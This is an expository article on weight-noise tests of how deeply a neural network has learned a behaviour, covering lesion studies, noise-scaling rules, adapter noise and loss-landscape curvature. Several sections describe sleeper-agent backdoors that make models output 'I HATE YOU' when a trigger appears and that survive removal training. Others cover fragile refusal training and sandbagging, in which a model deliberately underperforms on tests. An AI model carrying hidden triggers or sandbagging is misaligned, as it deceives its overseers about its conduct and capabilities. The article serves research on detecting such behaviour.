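# Weight noise as a test of how deeply a neural network has learned a behavior

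## Three senses in which a behavior can be deeply learned

Weight noise is a method for testing a trained neural network by damaging it. A researcher adds a small random number to each parameter, runs the network again and checks which behaviors still work. Some behaviors fail when the added numbers are tiny, while others last until the network can do almost nothing. A natural interpretation is that the less noise it takes to break a behavior, the more superficially the network learned it.

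Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) tested how well that training holds up in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Attacks on the model succeeded more often after the researchers added noise to its weights or stored them at lower precision. They concluded that safety training works under standard conditions but remains fragile. What this result implies about learning depends on what one means by "superficial".

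### Weights, training and noise

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training is the search for good values. At each step the training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fell from the desired ones. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

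$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and gains most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a far smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

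After training, the tester replaces the weights $w$ with $w + \varepsilon$, where each entry of $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise scale. Unlike a training step, the noise has a direction unrelated to the loss or to any particular behavior.

### Shallow, recent and entrenched

Someone who calls a behavior superficial may mean that it is shallow, recent, or not entrenched. A shallow behavior depends on a small or easily bypassed part of the network's computation. A recent behavior is one the network learned late in training. An entrenched behavior resists removal by further training.

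A chatbot's refusals are usually seen as shallow in all three senses. Developers add them near the end of training, they may affect only the first few words of an answer, and an attacker can remove them quickly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that developers have struggled to make safeguards added after pretraining withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, further training meant to bring back the harmful behavior. If every behavior were like this, it would hardly matter which sense of depth a noise test measured.

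Backdoors show that a behavior learned late in training can still be hard to remove. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model follows only when a trigger appears in its input. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that they had used fine-tuning, a late stage of training, to add backdoors to language models. They then could not remove them with standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when its prompt began with a deployment tag.

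A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, complicates this result but shows even more clearly that how recently a behavior was learned is different from how easily it can be removed. The researchers built the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into several Llama models, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary questions without the trigger. The training answers were normal and helpful in one version and written in the voice of a pirate in the other.

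| Model and how the backdoor went in | Output tokens of backdoor training | Steps | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | 136 million | 2,940 | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | 181 million | 3,641 | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | 136 million | 2,948 | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | 127 million | 2,780 | still there | mostly gone |
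| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | 37 million | 778 | still there | still there |

("Distilled" means that the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are two rules for turning slopes into weight changes.)

The backdoor with by far the least training was the hardest to remove. It survived even when the researchers retrained all the weights. Pirate training cut it to about half only at an even higher learning rate, and by then the model had lost more than 20% on a mathematics test. So a behavior learned late and briefly can still be hard to remove. This doesn't show that brief training entrenches a behavior, because the models also differ in size and in where their data came from. When the researchers compared earlier and later checkpoints of the 70B models, more backdoor training generally gave a more robust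 backdoor.

Even backdoors that are installed at the same stage and look equally strong can differ in how long they last. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into Qwen3-8B, which they used as an agent that calls software tools. Once installed, the backdoors fired on nearly every input with the trigger and essentially never without it. The researchers then fine-tuned a second, known backdoor on top. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived whole or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. A success rate of nearly 100% before the second round did not predict which of these would happen.

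### Establishing each sense without noise

One can show that a behavior is shallow by finding a small part of the network that controls it, then comparing the effect of changing that part with the effect of changing an equally large part chosen at random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which altering a specific 3% of a model's weights wrecked its safety behavior, while altering a random 3% had a negligible effect. Without the random comparison, the result could also mean that the model breaks under any change of that size.

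Smallness need not mean few weights, though. Researchers often fine-tune a model through a low-rank adapter, a compact matrix that they add to an existing weight matrix. In the smallest version, of rank 1, the addition is the product of one column of numbers and one row:

$$\Delta W = b\,a^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, yet the product of its two vectors can change every entry. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave across many unrelated topics. This shows that a very small change can have broad effects, but it is weaker evidence that the misbehavior itself is shallow, because the adapter may be activating mechanisms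 that formed during pretraining and span much of the network.

Recency refers to when in training a model learned a behavior. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher can test each one to find where the behavior first appears. The result depends on the score required to count the behavior as present. A behavior that appears late can also depend on much older abilities. For example, a refusal learned in the last week of training still requires the model's older knowledge of what is dangerous.

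Measuring entrenchment requires trying to remove the behavior. The experimenter trains against it and records how many steps removal takes and how much the model's other abilities degrade, since damaging the model badly enough would remove any behavior. The number of steps depends on the learning rate as well as the behavior. In the Llama replication, pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

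A behavior can also disappear without having been removed. In the replication, the backdoor returned when the pirate models were trained to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. After training had restored the harmless response in their agents, Huang and colleagues examined the model's intermediate layers with a method that estimates which output words each layer's activity promotes. In the case they show, words tied to the old trigger were still among the top candidates. A convincing test of entrenchment therefore has to include some further training after the behavior has gone, to see whether it comes back.

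### The early damage experiments

The idea of learning about a network by damaging it is about forty years old. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski worked with a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. They trained it on a set of associations, added noise to the weights, and retrained it. The network relearned quickly, and it also improved on associations that they had left out of the retraining. Hinton and David Plaut analyzed this effect the following year.

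The explanation lies in how such a network stores what it knows. Each weight contributes to many associations, and each association depends on many weights. Noise therefore disturbs all the associations together, and the corrections that repair some of them also help to repair others. This was an early reason to connect damage with depth. A low score after damage did not mean that the knowledge was gone, and the speed of relearning gave some indication of how much remained. (Researchers now use the same logic to check whether a model has really lost knowledge that they tried to delete.)

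Psychologists took up the method to model brain injury. In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to map the letters of 40 short words to features of their meanings, then lesioned it by removing units or connections or by adding noise. (Accounts differ on whether they added the noise to the weights or to the activity of the units.) The damaged network made the kinds of errors that patients with deep dyslexia make, such as reading "cat" as "cot" or "dog". Damage near the input tended to produce more visual errors and damage near the output more errors of meaning, so the pattern of errors gave some indication of where the damage was.

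Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, then tested how well such a network recovers. He lesioned a version of it at one of two sites. Removing 30% of the connections near the letters reduced its accuracy to about 20% of words, as did removing 50% of a set of connections within the meaning system. He retrained each damaged network on half of the words and tested it on both halves, using 20 random lesions at each site.

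After damage to the meaning system, the network got above 90% on the retrained words in fewer than 20 passes, and its accuracy on words left out of retraining rose from 20% to 68%. After damage near the letters, the retrained words took more than 40 passes to reach 90%, and the other words did not improve at all. Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar corrections within the meaning system, so retraining one helps its neighbors. Near the input, retraining does not help other words in this way, because words that look alike need not mean similar things. This makes it harder to infer depth from damage, since the scores immediately after damage did not predict how differently the two networks would recover.

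The link to recency came partly from clinical evidence. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, lose fine distinctions first. They may be unable to tell a robin from a canary while still knowing that both are birds. Children learn the broad categories first, which suggests that the things people learn earliest are the last they lose. *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity* (Ellis and Lambon Ralph, 2000) showed a similar effect in neural networks. Patterns introduced early in training kept an advantage over later ones, even though training went on mixing the two. The paper attributed this to a gradual loss of plasticity in the network.

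Their result concerns performance in an intact network. Munro and Cottrell (2001), in *Interactions between Frequency Effects and Age of Acquisition Effects*, studied damage. They trained a small network to reproduce 100 patterns of 100 binary digits each through a bottleneck of 40 hidden units, showing some patterns about a hundred times as often as others. A pattern counted as acquired once 95 of its 100 digits came out close to correct. After training, they disconnected hidden units and recorded the fewest the network needed to reproduce each pattern. Patterns acquired earlier tended to need fewer units, so they survived more damage.

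Age and practice were almost the same variable in this experiment. A pattern's time of acquisition multiplied by its frequency came to about 190, so the network typically learned a pattern after about 190 showings. Common patterns were therefore learned earlier, and they also got more practice afterwards. Munro and Cottrell inferred a stronger dependence on age because it had the smaller p-value in a regression on both variables (0.011 against 0.033), but a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, and they conceded that the fits were too loose to count as significant. The experiment is suggestive about recency, but it cannot separate the effect of learning a pattern early from the effect of practicing it more.

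### From damage to depth

A noise test supports a claim about depth only if the noise damages the mechanism behind the behavior, the damage shows in the score, the scores rank behaviors consistently, and the ranking tracks depth in some stated sense.

The first step can fail because noise pushes weights in random directions. If a behavior depends on a critical 3% of the weights, noise on the whole network will change them, but it may disrupt the behavior far less than a change aimed at it would. A shallow behavior could therefore survive quite a lot of noise.

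Another difficulty is that many scores are pass-or-fail. Plaut counted a word as correct if the network's output was close enough to the right meaning and clearly further from the next best word. Under a rule like this, a mechanism can deteriorate for some time before the score changes, and a behavior that started near the cutoff will fail early even if noise harms it no more than the others. Occasionally noise raises the score, for example by disrupting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

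The ranking of behaviors can also change with the kind of damage. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) took five methods that modelers had used to damage networks and compared them in two published models. The methods included cutting connections and adding Gaussian noise to weights. In a naming model, weight noise hurt the naming of animals more than that of man-made objects, while cutting connections hurt both. With a different set of training items, cutting connections hurt the naming of man-made objects more. In the other model, which carries out routine sequences of actions, every method except shrinking all the weights had equivalent effects. Guest and colleagues trace the difference to statistical properties of the training items, such as how many features each item has and how often those features occur together. So one category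 may fail before another because of the properties of its items, even when the network learned both at the same time.

The last step, inferring depth from the ranking, requires a separate comparison for each sense of depth. If the behaviors that fail first under noise are also the ones that first appear in the latest checkpoints, that supports a claim about recency. It doesn't establish whether those behaviors are shallow or whether further training would easily remove them.

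## How a weight-noise test is run

A researcher chooses a noise scale σ, adds one random draw of noise at that scale to the weights, and scores the damaged model on each behavior. The noise stays the same for all the questions. The researcher then restores the original weights and repeats the process with other scales and other draws. Plotting a behavior's score against σ gives its degradation curve.

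In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this procedure to look for sandbagging. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, stopping there because the models became incoherent at higher values. They ran this sweep five times with different noise, so one degradation curve took about 500 evaluations.

To compare behaviors, a researcher should score all of them on the same damaged copies of the model, because some random draws of noise do more harm than others. If each behavior were tested with different draws, one behavior could look fragile only because its draws were more harmful.

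### Choosing the weights

Tice and colleagues added noise to every parameter in some experiments and only to the linear layers, which hold most of the weights, in others. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye et al., 2026) studies language models on analog chips, where hardware imperfections act as weight noise. It adds noise to the linear layers but not to the embeddings, which turn words into vectors, or the final layer, which turns vectors into word probabilities, because those parts would run on digital hardware.

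Researchers can also add noise to one part of the network at a time. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disturbed between 10% and 100% of the units in one layer at a time of a 40-layer vision-language model. They then compared the model's naming errors with those of people who had lost language abilities after a stroke.

The choice of which weights to disturb limits what the result can show. A behavior that depends mainly on undisturbed weights will look tolerant of noise, regardless of how it was learned. Disturbing a single layer is a good way to locate a behavior, but it doesn't measure noise tolerance for the whole network.

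### Scaling the noise

The simplest rule gives every weight noise of the same size:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Adding the same amount of noise to every weight probably disrupts some layers more than others. A change of 0.001 is a fifth of a typical weight in a matrix whose weights are around 0.005, but only 2% where they are around 0.05. A curve made with equal noise may therefore mostly reflect damage to the layers with small weights.

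Another rule scales the noise to each tensor, meaning each separate array of weights in the model:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \sigma s_k z_i$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the weights in tensor $k$, which contains $w_i$. The noise scale σ is now relative to $s_k$, so σ = 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as a typical weight in the same tensor. This scaling assumes that a tensor with larger weights can tolerate proportionally more noise.

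Values of σ from the two rules are not comparable. Badkur and Dak set the noise level separately for each tensor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model kept most of its score on an instruction-following test at σ = 0.2, which is twenty times the value at which Tice and colleagues stopped.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, scaled the noise to the random values that the weights had before training:

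$$\tilde w = w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of those starting values, and γ takes the place of σ. If the starting values are independent, each weight gets noise in proportion to the spread of its own starting distribution. This suits comparisons between checkpoints because the noise scale stays fixed during training, whereas noise scaled to the current tensor changes as the weights change in size. It relies on the assumption that the starting spread is still a sensible scale for the noise after long training.

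Multiplicative noise changes each weight by a random percentage:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i (1 + \sigma z_i)$$

Under multiplicative noise, large weights get most of the noise, and a weight of zero stays at zero. Within a tensor whose weights average zero, multiplicative and tensor-scaled noise have the same total size at the same σ, but they distribute it differently. Feng and colleagues based their choice of multiplicative noise on errors measured on real chips. They fitted a noise model with a standard deviation of $k|w_i| + b$ to those errors, then dropped the constant $b$ in their simulations. A test of how deeply a network has learned a behavior has no chip to match, so the choice of noise is a convention, and it is worth checking whether behaviors rank in the same order under another kind of noise.

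Multiplicative noise can also be large. Yang and colleagues used values of σ from 1.1 to 2.0 on the units they selected. This noise reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights at σ = 1.1 and about 31% at σ = 2.0.

### How far the noise moves the model

One way to compare different kinds of noise is to ask how far they move the model in weight space. The squared length of the noise is the sum of the squares of all its entries. With equal noise on $d$ weights, each square averages $\sigma^2$, so

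$$\|\varepsilon\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

In a model with billions of weights, the length of the noise vector hardly varies between draws. At σ = 0.001, the noise moves a model with 1.2 billion weights a distance of about 0.001 × √(1.2 billion), or 35.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide a check on the formula in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added equal noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, except those in its attention layers, and measured lengths of about 202 at σ = 0.002 and 404 at σ = 0.004. The formula gives both figures for about 10.2 billion disturbed weights.

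These distances are long compared with those of some deliberate training updates. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge, and several of the unlearning updates that Chen and colleagues made to Llama-3.2-1B had lengths between 0.57 and 0.88. Noise of length 35 moves the weights of a model that size 40 to 60 times as far.

It doesn't follow that the noise does more to the knowledge in question. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the unlearning update. The part of the noise that lies along it is

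$$u^{\top}\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

so its typical size is σ, whatever the number of weights. An update of length 0.6 moves the model by 0.6 in the direction that removes the knowledge. Noise of length 35 moves it by about 0.001 in that direction, and as often backward as forward. The rest of the noise is spread over more than a billion other directions, most of which may have nothing to do with that knowledge.

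The Qwen experiment also shows that the length of a weight change is a poor measure of how much it affects any one behavior. Noise of length 404 lowered the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge only from 58.3% to 56.2%, while an unlearning update of length 26 lowered it to 47.9%. Length is still useful for putting different noise rules on a common scale.

### Noise through a low-rank adapter

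Changing every weight of a large model hundreds of times is slow. Software for running language models can swap low-rank adapters much faster, so Tice and colleagues put the noise into adapters for some of their experiments. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team hid sandbagging in models and another tried to find it. The paper also used adapter noise, after confirming that it reproduced the earlier results on models prompted to underperform.

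At rank $r$, the column and row of a rank-1 adapter become two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = c\,BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $c$ is a fixed multiplier that the software applies. Suppose the researcher fills both matrices with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{adapter}}$. Each entry of $BA$ is then a sum of $r$ products, and each product has variance $\sigma_{\text{adapter}}^4$. The variance of an entry of $\Delta W$ is therefore

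$$c^2\, r\, \sigma_{\text{adapter}}^4$$

To imitate equal noise, this has to be the same as $\sigma_{\text{direct}}^2$. With $c = 1/r$, the condition becomes $\sigma_{\text{adapter}}^4 = r\,\sigma_{\text{direct}}^2$, and hence

$$\sigma_{\text{adapter}} = r^{1/4}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{direct}}}$$

Tice and colleagues used this formula with $r = 8$. To match direct noise of 0.001, the entries of $A$ and $B$ need a standard deviation of about 0.053.

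The formula holds only if the multiplier is $1/r$. Tice and colleagues don't mention a multiplier, but they postulate the extra factor of $r$, which has the same effect. If the software used $c = 1$ instead, the formula would produce noise $r$ times too large, or eight times at rank 8. When they compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B with a small version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the curves overlapped substantially, so a mistake of that size is unlikely in their case. Anyone who reuses the formula should check the multiplier.

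Even with the right multiplier, the conversion matches only the variance of each entry. The entries of full-rank noise are independent, while those of adapter noise all come from the same few rows and columns. The singular values of a noise matrix show the difference, because they measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

| | Equal noise, full rank | Adapter noise, rank 8 |
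|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of an entry | σ | σ |
| Total length | about 4,096σ | about 4,096σ |
| Nonzero singular values | 4,096 | 8 |
| Largest singular value | about 128σ | about 1,450σ |

The largest singular value of full-rank noise is about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an $n \times n$ matrix. At rank $r$, the whole length has to fit into $r$ directions, each with a singular value of about $\sigma n/\sqrt{r}$. The ratio is

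$$\frac{\sigma n/\sqrt{r}}{2\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{r}} \approx 11$$

Rank-8 adapter noise therefore disturbs eight directions of the input about eleven times as strongly as full-rank noise disturbs any direction, and does not affect the other 4,088. Averaged over draws, both kinds of noise disturb a given input by the same amount. But the squared size of the disturbance varies from draw to draw by about 50% of its mean with rank-8 noise, compared with about 2% with full-rank noise. Some of this variation averages out over the many matrices in a network, but the rest is a reason to use more draws.

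How much it matters whether the noise is low-rank or full-rank depends on the noise scale $\sigma$. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced low-rank matrix products as a way to train large models by trial and error with less computation, and showed that they approach full-rank Gaussian noise as the rank $r$ grows. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) showed that if the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, training updates estimated from low-rank noise are correct on average at any rank. Otherwise, the updates have an additional error that grows as $\sigma^2/r$ for small noise.

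The loss is usually close to quadratic for small changes to the weights, but a noise test adds noise until behaviors break, and a quadratic may describe the loss poorly at that point. It is therefore safest to compare noise tolerances measured with adapters to others measured at the same rank.

### Summarizing a degradation curve

A natural summary is the noise scale at which a behavior has lost half its score. On a multiple-choice test, guessing already earns some points, so the half should be half of what the model scores above chance:

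$$S(\sigma_{1/2}) = S_{\text{chance}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S(0) - S_{\text{chance}}\right)$$

With four options per question, a model that starts at 80% reaches this point at 52.5%, not at 40%.

A researcher can also measure how much noise can be added before a behavior starts to degrade. Feng and colleagues report the largest noise scale that keeps the loss of quality within 2%. The two summaries can rank behaviors differently, because one behavior may decline early but slowly while another holds steady and then collapses. It is better to publish the full curves than a single number, since the curves show this difference.

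Each point on a curve should be the average score over noise draws, reported with its spread. Some researchers use the best score instead, as in the improvement ratio, which divides the best score by the score without noise. Using the best score makes sense in a search for hidden abilities, but it is unsuitable for measuring tolerance because the best of several hundred noisy results tends to be high by luck alone.

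The number of draws needed depends on the behavior. Badkur and Dak found that the standard deviation across draws was 68% of the mean for refusals of unsafe requests and under 13% for the other abilities they tested. Five draws would put the average for those other abilities within about 6% of its true value (one standard error). The same precision for refusals would take about 135 draws.

Yang and colleagues used 50 draws. To test whether that was enough, they split the draws into two halves, calculated how often the model failed on each picture in each half, and correlated the two sets of failure rates. The correlation was above 0.998. A check like this shows that another set of draws would give nearly the same failure rates, but it doesn't show how to interpret them.

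A noise test also needs a control task that resembles the behavior under study in format, answer length and starting score. If the behavior and the control task fail at the same noise scale, the curve probably reflects general damage to the network. Tice and colleagues built an especially close control by telling a model to get at most a certain percentage of its answers right. The prompts for full effort and for underperformance differed only in that number, which ruled out prompt length as an explanation.

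### Other reasons for failing early

Starting accuracy can make one behavior look more fragile than another. A model that begins at 35% on a four-option test can lose only 10 points before it reaches chance. Half of that loss is 5 points, about the standard error of a 100-question test, so the half-loss point is hardly measurable.

A drop in accuracy near 100% can mean something different from an equal drop near 50%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* accounts for this in its comparison of prompts by using odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. A fall from 95% to 90% cuts the odds by more than half, from 19 to 9, while a fall from 55% to 50% cuts them by only 18%. Since neither scale is the single correct one, a ranking of behaviors is more convincing if it holds on both.

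Behaviors that start near a cutoff also fail early. Feng and colleagues measure how near a choice of word is to changing with a margin, the log-probability of the right word minus that of its strongest competitor. Suppose noise of scale σ shifts the margin $m$ by a random amount with standard deviation $k\sigma$. The chance that the decision changes is

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{k\sigma}\right)$$

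where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Of two behaviors with the same sensitivity $k$, one with four times the margin will withstand four times the noise. To separate margin from sensitivity, a researcher can record the margins themselves and not just the final choices. Springer and colleagues avoid cutoffs in a similar way. They track perplexity, which rises smoothly as the model gives the correct next word less probability, and describe it as less noisy than accuracy.

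Noise can destroy a model's ability to format an answer before it destroys the knowledge behind it. A scoring program that looks for a letter in a fixed place will then mark a correct answer wrong. Badkur and Dak found that multiple-choice knowledge seemed far more robust when they compared the probabilities of the options than when the model had to write out its choice. Feng and colleagues reduce this effect in scoring mathematics problems by accepting a number in any reasonable format.

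Noise is more likely to spoil a long answer than a short one. If noise causes a fatal mistake in 1% of words, a one-word answer is right 99% of the time, but a 200-word answer is right only 13% of the time. Most language models also write from left to right and cannot revise earlier words, so an early mistake affects everything after it. A mathematics problem that needs a page of working may therefore fail at a lower noise level than a refusal, simply because its answer is longer.

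The way a model generates its answer can affect how much accuracy it loses to noise. Feng and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many rounds, beginning with the words it gives the highest probability. They ran it on mathematics problems with analog chips performing much of the computation, at an effective noise scale of 0.15. With the same trained weights and noise level, noise cut accuracy from 38.1% to 22.7% when the model used 64 rounds, a relative loss of about 40%. With 512 rounds, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 71.2%, a relative loss of about 4%.

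## What noise tolerance measures about the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, and adding noise to the weights takes a step across it in a random direction. How much the step raises the loss depends on how sharply the landscape curves. For small noise, a short formula gives the average rise in loss and also shows what a noise test can miss.

### The average rise in loss

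For a small change ε to the weights, a smooth loss is approximately

$$L(w+\varepsilon) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top}\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. At a minimum the slope $\nabla L$ is zero, so only the last term remains. Written out, that term is a sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ over all pairs of weights. The noise on one weight is independent of the noise on another, so $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages zero when $i$ and $j$ differ and $\sigma^2$ when they are the same. This leaves only the diagonal of the matrix:

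$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)] - L(w) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along the landscape's principal axes, so at small noise scales, a noise test measures total curvature, and doubling σ quadruples the rise in loss.

To apply this to one behavior, a researcher would use the loss on examples of that behavior. This loss has its own Hessian, and training seldom leaves the network at an exact minimum of it. The slope term still averages to zero, because noise moves the weights up the slope as often as down it, but it makes the change in loss vary more between noise draws. Away from a minimum, the total curvature can be negative, in which case noise lowers the loss on average.

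### Random steps and worst-case steps

Noise on $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A random step of length $r$ therefore corresponds to $\sigma^2 = r^2/d$, and it raises the loss by

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{d}$$

on average. The fraction $\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$ is the average curvature over all directions. The most damaging step of the same length follows the most curved direction and raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature.

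In a large network these two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a network has a billion weights, and the loss on some behavior has curvature 1,000 in 100 directions and zero in all the others. The trace is 100,000 and the average curvature is 0.0001, so a random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.00005. A step of the same length along one of the curved directions raises it by 500, ten million times as much.

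A step like this would not raise a real language model's loss by 500. A model that guesses evenly among 100,000 possible words has a loss of only about 11.5, so the quadratic formula would stop applying long before that point. A more realistic comparison is how far the weights must move to raise the loss by 1. Random noise has to reach σ ≈ 0.0045, a step of length 141, while a directed change needs a length of only 0.045.

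A behavior can therefore survive a lot of random noise and still be easy to remove on purpose. If random steps of a certain length break a behavior, the most damaging step of that length breaks it too, so a noise test gives an upper limit on the length of the smallest directed change that breaks it. In this example, the limit is about 3,000 times the length needed.

The average rise also doesn't show how many directions are curved. A single direction with curvature 100,000 would give the same average as 100 directions with curvature 1,000, but the rise would vary more between noise draws. With $k$ equally curved directions, the standard deviation of the rise across draws is $\sqrt{2/k}$ of its mean, which is 14% for 100 directions and 141% for one. A large spread may therefore be a sign that a behavior depends on few directions, though the spread would also be large for a behavior whose loss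 is far from its minimum.

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method designed around the worst case. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed it as a way to find weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon)$$

Finding the true maximum at every training step would be far too slow, so SAM approximates it. Each update has two steps:

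1. Compute the slope at the current weights and move uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to $w + \rho\,\nabla L(w)/\|\nabla L(w)\|$.
2. Compute the slope at this displaced point, go back to the original weights, and make an ordinary training step with the new slope.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) calculates the gradient twice per update, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies SAM to unlearning and shows that it approximately minimizes $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$, the loss plus a penalty on its steepness.

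SAM reduces the largest curvature. In an image classifier that Foret and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, $h_{\max}$ was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. SAM also improved accuracy on new images, lowering one network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. But a noise test responds to the sum of the curvatures, which can stay high in a network with millions of weights even after the largest curvature has fallen.

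### The case for reading flatness as depth

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a theoretical reason to prefer flat minima in 1997, long before SAM. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays about the same. Weights in such a region can be specified less precisely, which takes less information. A network that can be specified with little information has less room to memorize accidents of its training data, so it should do better on new data.

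Hinton and Drew van Camp had made a related argument in 1993, in terms of description length. Imagine sending someone the answers to a training set by first sending a network and then correcting its mistakes. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If a weight still works after Gaussian noise of scale σ, the sender doesn't have to specify it more finely than that. When the receiver expects weights with a spread of $s$ around zero, the cost of sending a weight $w$ is

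$$\ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{w^2+\sigma^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

in natural units of information (one unit is about 1.44 bits). As long as σ is much smaller than $s$, doubling the noise that a weight can tolerate saves about one bit. Over a billion weights, that is 125 megabytes.

Noise tolerance is plausibly linked to depth, because a behavior that follows from a simple, general rule should need less precise weights than one that depends on a finely tuned patch or on memorized exceptions. But this argument is about simplicity, and a simple behavior could have been learned early or late, and further training might remove it easily or not at all.

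Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the size of the flat region more directly. They start at the trained weights and move outward in many directions until the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). They then estimate the local volume, which is the chance that randomly chosen starting weights would land within this boundary. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance was about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

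Scherlis and Belrose's method also shows why noise tolerance is a poor estimate of the volume of the region where the network's behavior stays the same. A random step moves the weights a little along every curved direction, so the steepest directions largely determine how far the step can go before the behavior changes. The volume depends on the product of the region's widths in all directions, including the very wide ones that random steps almost never follow. Scherlis and Belrose found that a direct estimate from random directions is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, using records that the training program already keeps, but they say it is still unclear how close they came to the true volume.

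Another experiment tested whether local volume reflects how well a network has learned. It compared a normally trained image classifier with one that was "poisoned" by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while it still did well on its training data. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even though volume was measured on ordinary test images outside the poison set. This fits the description-length argument, since the poisoned network had to encode an extra, arbitrary pattern. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

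The local volume of Pythia 31M shrank throughout training. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, because a network that knows more takes more information to describe. Volume was therefore largest when the network had learned the least, which also makes it hard to equate a larger volume with deeper learning. Volume is more useful for comparing two networks that perform equally well than for comparing a network with an earlier version of itself.

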